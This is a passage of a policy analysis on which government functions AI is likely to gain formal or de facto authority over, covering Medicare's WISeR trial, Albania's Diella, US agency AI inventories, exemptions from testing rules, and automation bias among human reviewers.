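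Central data do not predict adoption well, because nearly every body in the table had them, including those that dropped their systems. They are probably necessary for matching and fraud models but not for software that reads one file at a time. Discretion is also a poor predictor of adoption, and in China its effect was the opposite of what the usual theory predicts.

Legal permission barely predicts adoption, because every one of these bodies was allowed to use AI as an aid. But it is the best predictor of how much authority software has. No software in the table decides a contested case, even in courts with many tools, and software decides alone only where a statute lets it, as with German payment orders or Estonian unemployment benefits. The amount of discretion a decision takes predicts authority almost as well, since legislatures mostly give such permission for decisions that need little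 judgment. These cases can't separate the two factors, because none has a law allowing software to make decisions that take wide discretion. Australia's law would permit that for social security, and Britain's would for disability benefits, so those countries will be a better test.

The law also covers only formal authority. Chinese and Brazilian courts have similar rules, but a Chinese judge's superiors receive warnings, which probably makes the software harder for the judge to ignore. Nobody has published data on how often judges in each country accept the software's suggestions, which would settle this.

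India and Amsterdam are the hardest cases to explain. India had central data, enormous pressure and at least some money, but after five years it had little more than pilots. A lack of processors explains why one tool was delayed, but not why progress was slow overall. In Amsterdam, data, law and money all allowed the city to go ahead. Sweden is almost as hard to explain. How much outsiders knew about the model changed between the years when the agency used it and the day it stopped, but nothing in Sweden's row of the table did.

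### Why eight cases can't settle it

Five causes that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so eight cases can cover at most a quarter of the combinations. In practice, eight cases cover fewer because the causes often occur together. A country with a national court database usually also has a central body that paid for it, technical staff who run it and officials who want to use it. If that country adopts AI, any of these could be the reason.

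Researchers and journalists also know these cases because something notable happened in them. Amsterdam, for example, was among the first cities to publish a register of its algorithms, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). A city that quietly dropped or kept a bad model would not appear in the table. Better records would only partly solve this problem. The same paper examined Canada's federal register of 409 AI systems and found that it systematically leaves out the discretion and training of the people who run them, so even a complete list of systems would leave one column of the table mostly blank.

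### The case for political leadership

A rival explanation is that agencies adopt AI when their leaders want it, whatever their data, law or caseload. Every early adopter in the table had such a leader. China's program came from the top of its court system. A deputy attorney general, Juan Corvalán, championed Prometea. Glaze and colleagues say that many key steps at Social Security would not have happened without strategic leadership. In Amsterdam, the city official in charge of welfare, Rutger Groot Wassink, backed the fraud model and then ended it.

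Brazil may be the best example. A 2004 constitutional amendment created the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which at first dealt mostly with administrative oversight and discipline. It has since taken on planning, regulation and innovation for the courts, according to *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026). A 2019 order from the council set up an innovation program around the electronic filing system, and *Inteligencia artificial en los tribunales brasileños* (Siqueira, Cardin and Saldanha) treats it as the starting point for AI in the courts. Neither the United States nor India has an equivalent body that can set common AI rules for every court. Leadership, meaning someone with the power to act for the whole system, therefore explains the Indian case better than any column of the table.

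But it is easy to find a leader after a project has succeeded. There must be many enthusiastic officials whose ideas went nowhere, but people rarely write book chapters about them. India's Supreme Court judges and ministers have praised AI for years, yet the result was only pilots, so support from important people is not enough. Calling that support "leadership" only when it works makes the explanation circular.

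Timing is also a problem for this reading. Brazil's council had an AI policy by 2020, but most of the projects in its latest survey began in 2024 or 2025, after language models became cheap and good at legal text. The survey may have missed many older projects, but more than half of those it found use generative AI, and leadership alone couldn't have produced them in 2020. Leaders seem to have more influence over whether an overloaded court adopts a new technology than over when the technology becomes useful.

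They have had much less effect on who has the authority to decide. The leaders of China's courts are about as powerful and as keen on AI as any in the world, but they still let only judges decide cases, as did the leaders of Brazil's courts.

A change of leader would be a fairer test than another success story because the caseload, data and law would stay roughly the same. The president of Brazil's Supreme Court also heads the council, and Fachin's two-year term ends in September 2027.

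## Where will advanced AI first hold real authority?

Eight cases can't prove which cause of adoption matters most, but we can still score government functions on every cause, rank them, and check whether the ranking holds when the causes are weighted differently. The ranking here concerns de facto authority, because the law can stop software from making official decisions but can't easily stop officials from following its advice.

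### Scores for eight functions

Each function gets 0 to 4 points for each of four causes. It gets 4 points for data when employers, banks or other outsiders report the facts that decide a case in a standard form, and 0 when an official has to learn them by listening to people. Discretion is scored in reverse, so a function gets 4 points when the rules leave officials almost nothing to choose. Resources cover money, technical staff and ready-made products that an agency can buy. Pressure covers the workload relative to staff and the damage caused by delays and errors.

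Visitor visas score 11 out of 16. Governments hold passport and travel records, but applicants supply their own bank statements and employers' letters, so data get 2. The rules list requirements, but an officer also has to judge whether the visitor will go home, so discretion gets 2. Fees help pay for software, and several countries already use it, so resources get 3. Applications arrive in huge numbers, so pressure gets 4.

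The scores are illustrative, and a reader could reasonably move many of them by a point.

| Function | Data | Little discretion | Resources | Pressure | Total | Can software alone make the official decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax assessment | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 14 | Yes, in Germany |
| Benefit eligibility | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 | Yes, in Britain and Australia |
| Medical prior approval | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 | Approvals only, in a US trial |
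| Visitor visas | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | Yes, in Australia |
| Audit selection | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | There is no official decision to make |
| Small civil claims | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Undisputed claims only, in Germany |
| Procurement | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | No, in Albania |
| Criminal sentencing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No |

Medical prior approval is an insurer's agreement, made before a treatment, to pay for it. It gets full points for resources because the companies that review requests can take their pay from the savings, so an agency needs little money up front. Audit selection gets only 2 for pressure because a tax agency short of auditors gains little from a better list of people to audit.

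Legal permission adds no points, but software can't hold formal authority without it. A function can therefore score 14 and still need an official's signature, or score 4 and have software quietly influence every decision. This limit doesn't block audit selection, because choosing a return to examine doesn't settle what anyone owes. Software could pick every audit without any court having to accept its output as a decision.

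### How the ranking changes with the weights

The four causes probably don't matter equally. In the earlier comparison of courts and agencies, pressure was most closely related to whether they adopted AI, while discretion was more closely related to how much the software decided. Doubling the pressure score raises the visa total to 2 + 2 + 3 + 8 = 15. The last column leaves out data and discretion, as if software could read any file and use judgment as well as an official.

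| Function | Equal weights | Pressure doubled | Discretion doubled | Resources and pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax assessment | 14 | 17 | 18 | 6 |
| Benefit eligibility | 11 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| Medical prior approval | 11 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Visitor visas | 11 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| Audit selection | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Small civil claims | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Procurement | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Criminal sentencing | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

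Tax assessment stays first unless one cause is weighted more than four times as heavily as each of the others, or data and discretion are given no weight. Sentencing is last or joint last in every column. The order of benefits, medical approval and visas is not meaningful, because a one-point change in any score reorders them. Small claims and procurement are also too close to rank.

Advanced AI won't necessarily take over tax assessment first, even though it ranks first, because cheap rules-based software already does much of that work. The next three functions still rely on people to read documents, so advanced AI has the most authority to gain there.

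The scores are partly based on the behavior they are supposed to predict, which is an obvious weakness of the method. For example, anyone who knows that German tax offices automate will give tax a high score. Systems that governments launched or announced in 2025 and 2026 offer a fairer check.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Medicare is the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65. Its private plans have long required prior approval, but traditional Medicare, which pays doctors directly, rarely has. On January 1, 2026, traditional Medicare began a trial of prior approval called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, plans to continue the trial until the end of 2031.

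Under the trial, a doctor who wants to give a patient a spinal injection can first request approval from a private company, which reviews the request with the help of AI. If the company approves the request, Medicare's regular claims contractor will generally pay. If it refuses, the contractor has to deny the claim. If a doctor gives the injection without requesting approval, the same company reviews the claim before any payment. Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and they can appeal a denied claim.

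GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the claims contractors to these companies. This is unusually clear evidence that power has shifted to the companies. Whether it has shifted further, to their software, depends on the clinicians they employ, because CMS requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on every refusal. CMS sets no such requirement for approvals, so software could issue those alone.

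Nobody has published how long those clinicians spend on a case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the program's records and found that two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, or over 300 per working day. Reviewing those refusals would take about seven full-time clinicians at ten minutes each, but less than one at one minute each. Staffing records would show which estimate is closer, as would the share of the software's proposed refusals that clinicians overturn.

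The companies earn a percentage of the savings from requests that never lead to a paid claim. Suppose a company gets $200 for each such request and wrongly refuses 100 patients. Sixty get approval after their doctors resubmit, 10 win on appeal and 30 give up. The company earns $6,000, all from the 30 who gave up. CMS cuts the pay of companies that score poorly on speed and accuracy, but only by 5 to 10% according to EFF's records, so this company would still keep at least $5,400.

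High refusal rates don't prove that the software or the clinicians are wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, and some of the spending looks strange. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health research organization KFF, found that traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, mostly because of higher prices. A careful reviewer might refuse many requests for skin substitutes.

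The early failures were mostly administrative. One of the companies, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. The missed deadline apparently had more effect on its decisions than the incentive to refuse requests. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes CMS letters to four of the six companies. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and another had sent no decision letters.

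Delaying approval is also a form of power. The office of Senator Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who opposes the trial, reported that approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for spinal injections, though no official had decided to deny any of them treatment.

Medicare's trial is small. KFF counted about 207,500 people in the six states who used one of the covered services in 2024, but a planning document in EFF's records lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. The trial belongs in the second group of the ranking because a private company's decision already binds the agency's contractor and software can approve treatment without a person. It launched six months after its announcement in mid-2025 because CMS bought the reviewing as a service and didn't have to build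 anything.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has transferred the least power to AI despite making the boldest announcement. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed a chatbot named Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella was to assess every bid independently and help make tenders "100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

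Rama has since said, in a speech published by the Albanian Government, that the competent commission will keep the final decision and that the move to AI procurement is at an advanced stage. In November 2026 he also said that decisions would remain human, but he described the government as ready to start building the new system, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government announcement from the Media and Information Agency. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, the agency reports in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

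The plan may still give Diella real influence. Diella would collect each company's documents from more than 40 public registers, so that no official could alter them. It would also help write technical specifications, calculate the maximum price and examine bids. Whoever writes the specification can often decide the winner, for example by requiring garbage trucks to have an engine that only one company sells.

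Corruption could also enter through the software's makers. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. Rama has responded to doubts about manipulation by saying that every step will be open to audit, but that would help only if someone outside the agency does the auditing.

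Procurement scored 6, and Albania's experience so far is consistent with that. The pressure there is political, because Albania wants to join the European Union and needs to show progress against corruption. A count of cases per official would miss this pressure. Scoring it 3 would raise procurement's total to 8, still below audit selection.

### Agents in the Emirates and at the IRS

The United Arab Emirates is a better test of how money and leadership affect adoption. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, said in January 2025 that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become an "AI-native" government by 2027, with every process automated. In October 2025 it presented what it called an AI public servant, an agent in its government services app that can renew licenses, pay bills and book appointments for residents. The federal government announced that an AI system would get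 an advisory seat in the cabinet from January 2026.

Most of that isn't authority over anyone. An agent that pays a resident's electricity bill acts for the resident, and an adviser without a vote only recommends. Renewing a license is closer, because it requires a check that the holder still qualifies. If the agency's own software does the check and issues the license, it decides alone, though a written rule could do the same for a simple renewal. A useful measure of the software's authority would be how many renewals it refuses without an official's involvement, but that figure doesn't seem to be public. Abu Dhabi could therefore meet its 2027 target without outsiders learning whether AI decides more than it did before.

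The Emirates would score 4 for resources in nearly every row. If AI agents there start refusing visas or benefits on their own while richer democracies hold back, that will suggest that the weights above understate the importance of money and political will.

Despite its money problems, the US tax agency, the IRS, began introducing AI agents made by Salesforce in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices in November 2025. Salesforce said the agents would not make final decisions or pay out money. They find and summarize documents, which matters most in appeals, where the summary may be the first thing an official reads.

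The IRS's scoring tools probably have more influence. Money reports that the agency's policy now labels AI as high-impact if it influences whether a taxpayer is audited or which parts of a return the audit covers. The IRS also paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for choosing cases, though it is unclear whether the agency will continue with them. Danny Werfel, who led the IRS until 2025 and now advises an AI tax preparation service, compared the tools to having a chess computer at the examiner's side. By that comparison, an examiner who followed the tool's recommendation would still formally make the decision, but the tool would have largely determined it.

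In all four places, people still hold formal authority over refusals, as far as public records show. Agencies use the most advanced software to read, summarize and recommend. Old rules-based programs, such as Germany's tax system, still have more formal power than any language model.

### Will language models reverse the old order?

Language models are best at work that older software couldn't do, such as interpreting free-form text. Immigration officers read interviews and reports on conditions abroad, rule writers read comments and old regulations, and appeals officials read whole files. If form-processing agencies adopted AI first because their data was structured, agencies that work mainly with text could now overtake them.

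In the last column of the second table, where data and discretion no longer count, medical approval and visas lead with 7 points, tax and benefits fall to 6, and sentencing and procurement are last with 3. The reversal is partial even on assumptions that favor it, because courts also lack money and suppliers. But these scores can change. Cheap models raise everyone's resources, and AI-written lawsuits add to the pressure on courts. If small claims rose to 3 for resources and 4 for pressure, it would tie for first.

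Immigration is the strongest candidate. Since 2018 Canada has let software decide that the simplest visitor visa applicants are eligible, while officers do the security checks and make every refusal. Britain's Home Office has tested language models on asylum files. In a pilot it evaluated in 2025, a tool that summarized interviews saved about 23 minutes a case, though 9% of its summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Those models are now old, so the error rate should have fallen a lot. The time saved will persuade managers to adopt such tools.

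An asylum applicant might tell an officer that police beat him after a protest. A model can find that he gave two different dates and that newspapers reported a protest on only one of them. It can't determine whether he lied or misremembered, and the officer can't be certain either. But if the model's summary opens with "inconsistent dates", the officer will start the interview with doubts she might not otherwise have had. The summary could gain de facto authority even though credibility is as hard to judge as before, which is the reason for keeping a human officer.

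Rule drafting looks easier, since a department can check a draft against the statute and rewrite it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations. But there is little sign in public documents that the practice has spread. Atkinson and O'Bryan found no AI-written text in US Federal Register documents that mention AI, up to April 2026, or in releases from the White House science office. The detector they used flagged about 13% of the text from China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's AI rules. The sample doesn't separate the regulator's rules from its other publications, and the detector has had few independent tests in Chinese.

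A drafting model has no authority over any one person, but a sentence it drafts can affect millions. If the model writes "income in any month" where an official would have written "average income", a caseworker years later won't know there was a choice. Ministers who sign the rules and members of the public who comment on them could notice the wording, but few people read that closely.

Appeals suit AI in some ways because they involve a lot of text and often settled law, which language models have applied more consistently than judges in experiments. But appeals exist to catch mistakes in the first decision. If a benefits office and its tribunal used the same model, the tribunal would tend to repeat the office's errors and wrongly refuse the same claimants again. That is a reason to keep people deciding appeals, or at least to use a different model.

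Language models will probably reorder the middle of the ranking and leave the bottom unchanged. Like benefits offices, immigration and medical approvals have large volume, suppliers who want the work, and decisions that officials already make from files. In both, a wrong approval usually does less visible harm than a wrong refusal, so agencies can let software approve cases before they let it refuse them.

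### How fast institutions will hand over work

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on change in people and organizations than on the software's ability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that people can verify and on open-ended ones. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly concludes that the benefits in government depend on changes in routines, structure and culture, but the paper reviews other work and adds no data.

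In Germany, the share of income tax cases that software finishes alone grew by only 1.9 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2024, when it reached 16.7%, despite excellent data and legal permission. The software itself does not explain this slow growth. At that pace, software would finish half of all cases in about 2042.

In the opposing forecasts, AI becomes so much better than people that institutions can't keep refusing to use it. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI surpassing the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2027, with officials increasingly relying on its advice. Supporters can point out that software has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, much sooner than most people expected. A government that declined such help would fall behind those that accepted it.

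Medicare's trial counts against the institutional view, because an agency known for its paperwork took only six months to hand over the power to refuse payment. Brazil's courts started most of their listed AI projects within two years. Institutions can move fast when they can buy the whole task from someone else, or when officials can use a tool without asking permission. But Medicare's launch went badly for reasons Kapoor and his co-authors would expect, such as unfinished portals and unsent letters.

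The two sides are partly forecasting different things. Formal authority changes through statutes, contracts and court rules, which move slowly, and better software does little to speed them up. De facto authority changes whenever an official stops disagreeing with a system's advice, which requires no vote and should happen more often as the advice improves. The Wisconsin bail trial found only a small effect on judges, but the tool's advice was mediocre. Nobody has run the same trial with advice clearly better than the judges' own, and such a trial would do more to settle the debate over pace than another benchmark.

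If AI does gain de facto authority faster than formal authority, an agency's rules will become a poor guide to whether officials or software make its decisions. A country could have a firm ban on automated refusals even though its officials overrule the software in only one case in a thousand.

### Defense and security

The ranking leaves out armies and intelligence agencies, which may be ahead of every function it includes. US defense and intelligence bodies are exempt from the public inventories, and other countries disclose no more. In 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan's text detector flagged about 10% of the text in the US Army's journal *Military Review* as AI-generated, the highest figure for any American source in the sample. This is limited evidence, since officers who write essays with a chatbot may not use one to plan operations.

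Some military software has made decisions on its own for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which dates from around 1980, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself once its crew switches it to automatic. Radar supplies the data, the rule is simple, navies are well funded, and the crew has only seconds to respond. It would score perhaps 15 out of 16 on the same scale, one point more than tax assessment.

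In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems only help analysts. If the officers are right, Lavender had de facto authority over whom to attack, even though a person formally approved every strike.

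That kind of targeting can't be scored reliably because outsiders can't judge the data. Resources and pressure would both get 4 and discretion 0, but data could deserve anything from 0 to 4. The total would therefore fall between 8 and 12, from just above the score for small claims to just above the score for benefits. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify how much time that judgment requires.

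### Five predictions

The forecast is useful only if events can contradict it, so each prediction has a date and a probability.

The Medicare trial's survival depends more on Congress than on the trial's accuracy. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But a Republican-led House committee had already voted to cut off the trial's funding. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take over both chambers on January 3. A spending bill could end the trial, and a president who wanted to keep it would have to veto the whole bill.

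If the recent trend continued, the share for German taxes would reach about 22% for 2027, so the prediction leaves some room for a slowdown. The visa prediction tests the reversal argument, which would be much stronger if the prediction failed.

| Prediction | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| On December 31, 2027, Medicare's trial will still be reviewing requests in at least one state | 55% | A law or CMS notice that ends it, or its status on that date |
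| By December 31, 2027, Albania will not have awarded a contract in a tender where Diella scored the bids | 70% | The first award notice or evaluation report that shows such scores |
| German tax offices will finish more than 20% of income tax cases for 2027 without an official | 75% | The federal government's figures, probably in 2028 |
| By December 31, 2028, no OECD country will let a language model grant visas or residence permits without an official reading the file | 60% | A statute, official notice or published assessment that describes such a system |
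| By December 31, 2029, no US federal court and no court in England and Wales will issue a final judgment in a contested case without a judge's approval | 95% | A statute or court rule that allows it, or the first such judgment |

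## Where will oversight be thinnest?

US federal courts will probably still require a judge's approval for every contested judgment in 2029, but a judge can approve a draft without checking it. Real oversight of a government AI system requires that outsiders know the system exists, that someone tests it, that the people it affects can contest the result, and that the officials who review its output have enough time to disagree with it.

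A public body can do well on some parts of oversight and badly on others. A benefits office might list its software publicly and tell every claimant how to appeal, yet never measure how often the software wrongly refuses someone. Another office might test its software carefully but give each caseworker 400 recommendations a day, too many to review carefully.

The best evidence comes from the United States, where agencies have to publish details about their riskiest AI, so outsiders can see what is missing.

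### What outsiders can see

The largest gap in the US inventories is deliberate, because the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security uses in other agencies are exempt. Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that these are often the uses outsiders most want to know about. Their text detector needs no cooperation from the government, but it finds only AI-written text that an agency has published, so it would miss a model that ranks targets.

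Civilian agencies can withhold entries too. GAO reported that 65 of the IRS's 126 AI use cases in June 2025 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt from publication as research projects. The agency's internal list was supposed to include everything, but it left out several tools that the Criminal Investigation unit had bought to gather online information for criminal cases. Officials there blamed unclear instructions about commercial products and said listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven entries.

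The IRS had also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities. The officials in charge of the contract didn't know the company used any AI, so they could hardly check it. As of May 2025, the IRS purchasing office had not searched existing contracts for other examples.

Published lists contain other kinds of error. In 2024 GAO found that Homeland Security didn't verify whether the entries in its inventory were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries wasn't. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI in the Federal Government* estimated that the 240 systems the Justice Department reported covered only about 100 to 110 distinct uses. Twelve of the 240 systems read license plates, so a defense lawyer trying to find out which one spotted her client's car would have twelve to consider.

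Canada's federal register is a fuller list, but it still omits details about the systems it covers. Das and colleagues found that almost a quarter of its 409 entries don't specify what data the system uses. Many entries describe software that classifies or summarizes but don't mention that it can be wrong. One border agency tool flags high-risk travelers and goods using 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

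The register doesn't list Chinook by name. Chinook is a tool that helps Canadian immigration officers process applications for visitor visas and for study and work permits. The government may have listed it under another name or decided that it isn't AI. Either way, an applicant who has read about Chinook in the news can't find it there by that name.

Outsiders may also struggle to reconstruct what happened in an individual case. In August 2026 the US National Archives told agencies that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). That advice is reasonable when a chatbot fixes someone's grammar, but if an official reads an AI summary of a claim and the agency doesn't keep the summary, nobody can later compare it with the file.

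### How agencies avoid the testing rules

The written federal rules for high-impact AI are strict. An agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, have someone who didn't build it review that assessment, and monitor the system for harm. It must train the staff, limit the damage if the system fails, and offer an appeal. OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using noncompliant systems.

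According to Brookings, the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required risk information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems that agencies had deployed. An agency may have tested a system without filling in the form, and most agencies compiled their inventories before the April deadline. Veterans Affairs has since filled in every field for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, but Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services were among the agencies that had posted no update by then.

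A completed form doesn't prove that testing was done, either. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished.

An agency can also avoid the rules by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had moved 32 out of the riskier category and eight into it, while 175 stayed in it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including some that sort threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the system's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

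Brookings attributes this to a change in the rules. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's cover AI that is a principal basis for one. But the change is smaller than it sounds, because the Biden administration's 2024 memo already used "principal basis" to define AI that affects people's rights, as *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) shows. The looser phrase came from the memo's list of uses that agencies should presume to be risky. Agencies may therefore have become more willing to use an exception that already existed.

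In January 2026, Homeland Security listed 51 active use cases as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It therefore exempted nearly half of the systems that might have had to follow the rules for high-impact AI. The department exempted ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers find people to arrest, on the grounds that it only supplies addresses. The department also never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE, according to Loftus (2026) in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*.

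Another exempt system is a surveillance tower that scans the border, identifies moving objects that are probably people, and alerts agents. The department says the tower merely reports what it detects. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that the alerts determine where armed officers go because agents can't watch the whole border. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that has sued the administration. The point about the tower is still a good one, because agents can dismiss a false alert but can't respond to a person the software never flagged.

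Judges in the Wisconsin bail trial disagreed with about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. The evidence doesn't support, as a general rule, Froude's stronger claim that people can't review an AI output independently after seeing it.

Some downgrades are reasonable. In April the Energy Department reclassified two general office assistants, which are unlikely to make decisions about people. But agencies don't always explain their downgrades. In July, Homeland Security removed the high-impact label from a tool that checks travelers' identities, gave no reason, and deleted the information it had published about the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE moved a license plate reader that had been in use since September 2025 back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries. Small, short pilots are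 exempt from most of the rules.

The exception may soon cover more hiring software. In August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). ICE had labeled its own résumé-scoring tool high-impact before retiring it.

Agencies can also ask their chief AI officer to waive a safeguard. They had rarely done so by April 2026, when FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories didn't mention waivers. One of the few waivers in use was at an Energy Department laboratory. Relabeling a system is easier than getting a waiver, and neither requires OMB's approval.

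Homeland Security has since made waivers far more powerful. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that, under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the department's chief AI officer can waive any of its AI requirements, including bans on uses such as improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that the officer can grant one without consulting the department's privacy and civil rights staff, telling Congress or the public, or setting an end date.

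Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and ICE have failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. The criticism is fair, but DHS also looks bad partly because it has published enough for critics to compare successive versions of its inventory. Langevin counted it among the better-organized agencies, with central oversight and detailed inventories.

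### Contesting a decision before it does harm

Tax and benefits agencies are strongest on appeals. Taxpayers can challenge a bill before paying it, and US benefits claimants can ask for a hearing. Neither needs to know that software was involved, because the appeal is against the decision itself. If the software misread a payslip, the claimant can win by producing the payslip.

Appeals work badly when the software's output isn't a decision. A taxpayer can't appeal being chosen for an audit, even though an audit can take months of her time, and a claimant can't appeal a fraud score. According to Langevin's comparison, the 2024 rules required agencies to tell people about AI that affected their rights and, in some cases, to let them opt out, while the 2025 rules dropped both requirements and kept the appeal requirement.

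In immigration enforcement, an appeal can come too late. In May 2025, ICE started using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets agents photograph someone and compare the face with government records. According to the inventory the following January, ICE had not finished assessing the app's effects or set up a way to contest its results. The department had filled in most such gaps by July.

Suppose the app mistakes a citizen on his way to work for a man with a deportation order. The citizen needs someone to correct the mistake within minutes. Even if he wins an appeal three months later, he will have spent time in detention and may have lost his job. An effective safeguard would have to work on the street, for example by requiring agents to accept other proof of identity. The inventory doesn't show whether they do.

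Agencies also disagree about which systems need an appeal. Homeland Security labeled a new airport screening tool high-impact but marked the appeal requirement "not applicable". Bowman objected that the tool could cause someone to miss a flight or be detained. The State Department published nothing about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact systems.

People usually cannot appeal decisions made in war. Some governments compensate the families of civilians they kill by mistake, but a family would have to learn that a strike was an error before it could ask whether software had contributed.

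### Seventy-two seconds per case

When an agency argues that its software isn't the principal basis for a decision, it usually points to the official who reviews the output. Experiments show that such reviewers often miss the software's mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a flight simulation, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid told students to do something the gauges showed was wrong, they did it about 65% of the time.

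Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

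As software improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to catch. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images, similar to airport X-rays, for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A caseworker who finds one mistake a week is also looking for something rare, and she may start to skim files without ever deciding to trust the software.

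Evidence from government work is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that officials defer more to software than to people. It doesn't show that they review advice well, because they may defer too much to both. The civil servants also took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had unusual reason to be careful. The experiments didn't test how people review advice when they have several hundred cases waiting.

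Suppose a caseworker gets 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has an average of 72 seconds for each case. Say she can glance at a case and accept the recommendation in 30 seconds, but needs 15 minutes to overrule it, because she has to read the file and write down her reasons. If she overrules D cases, the work takes 30 × (400 − D) + 900 × D seconds, which fits into her 28,800-second day only if D is 19 or less.

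| Cases per day | Average seconds per case | Most she can overrule | Lowest possible acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 29 | 71% |
| 200 | 144 | 26 | 87% |
| 400 | 72 | 19 | 95% |
| 600 | 48 | 12 | 98% |

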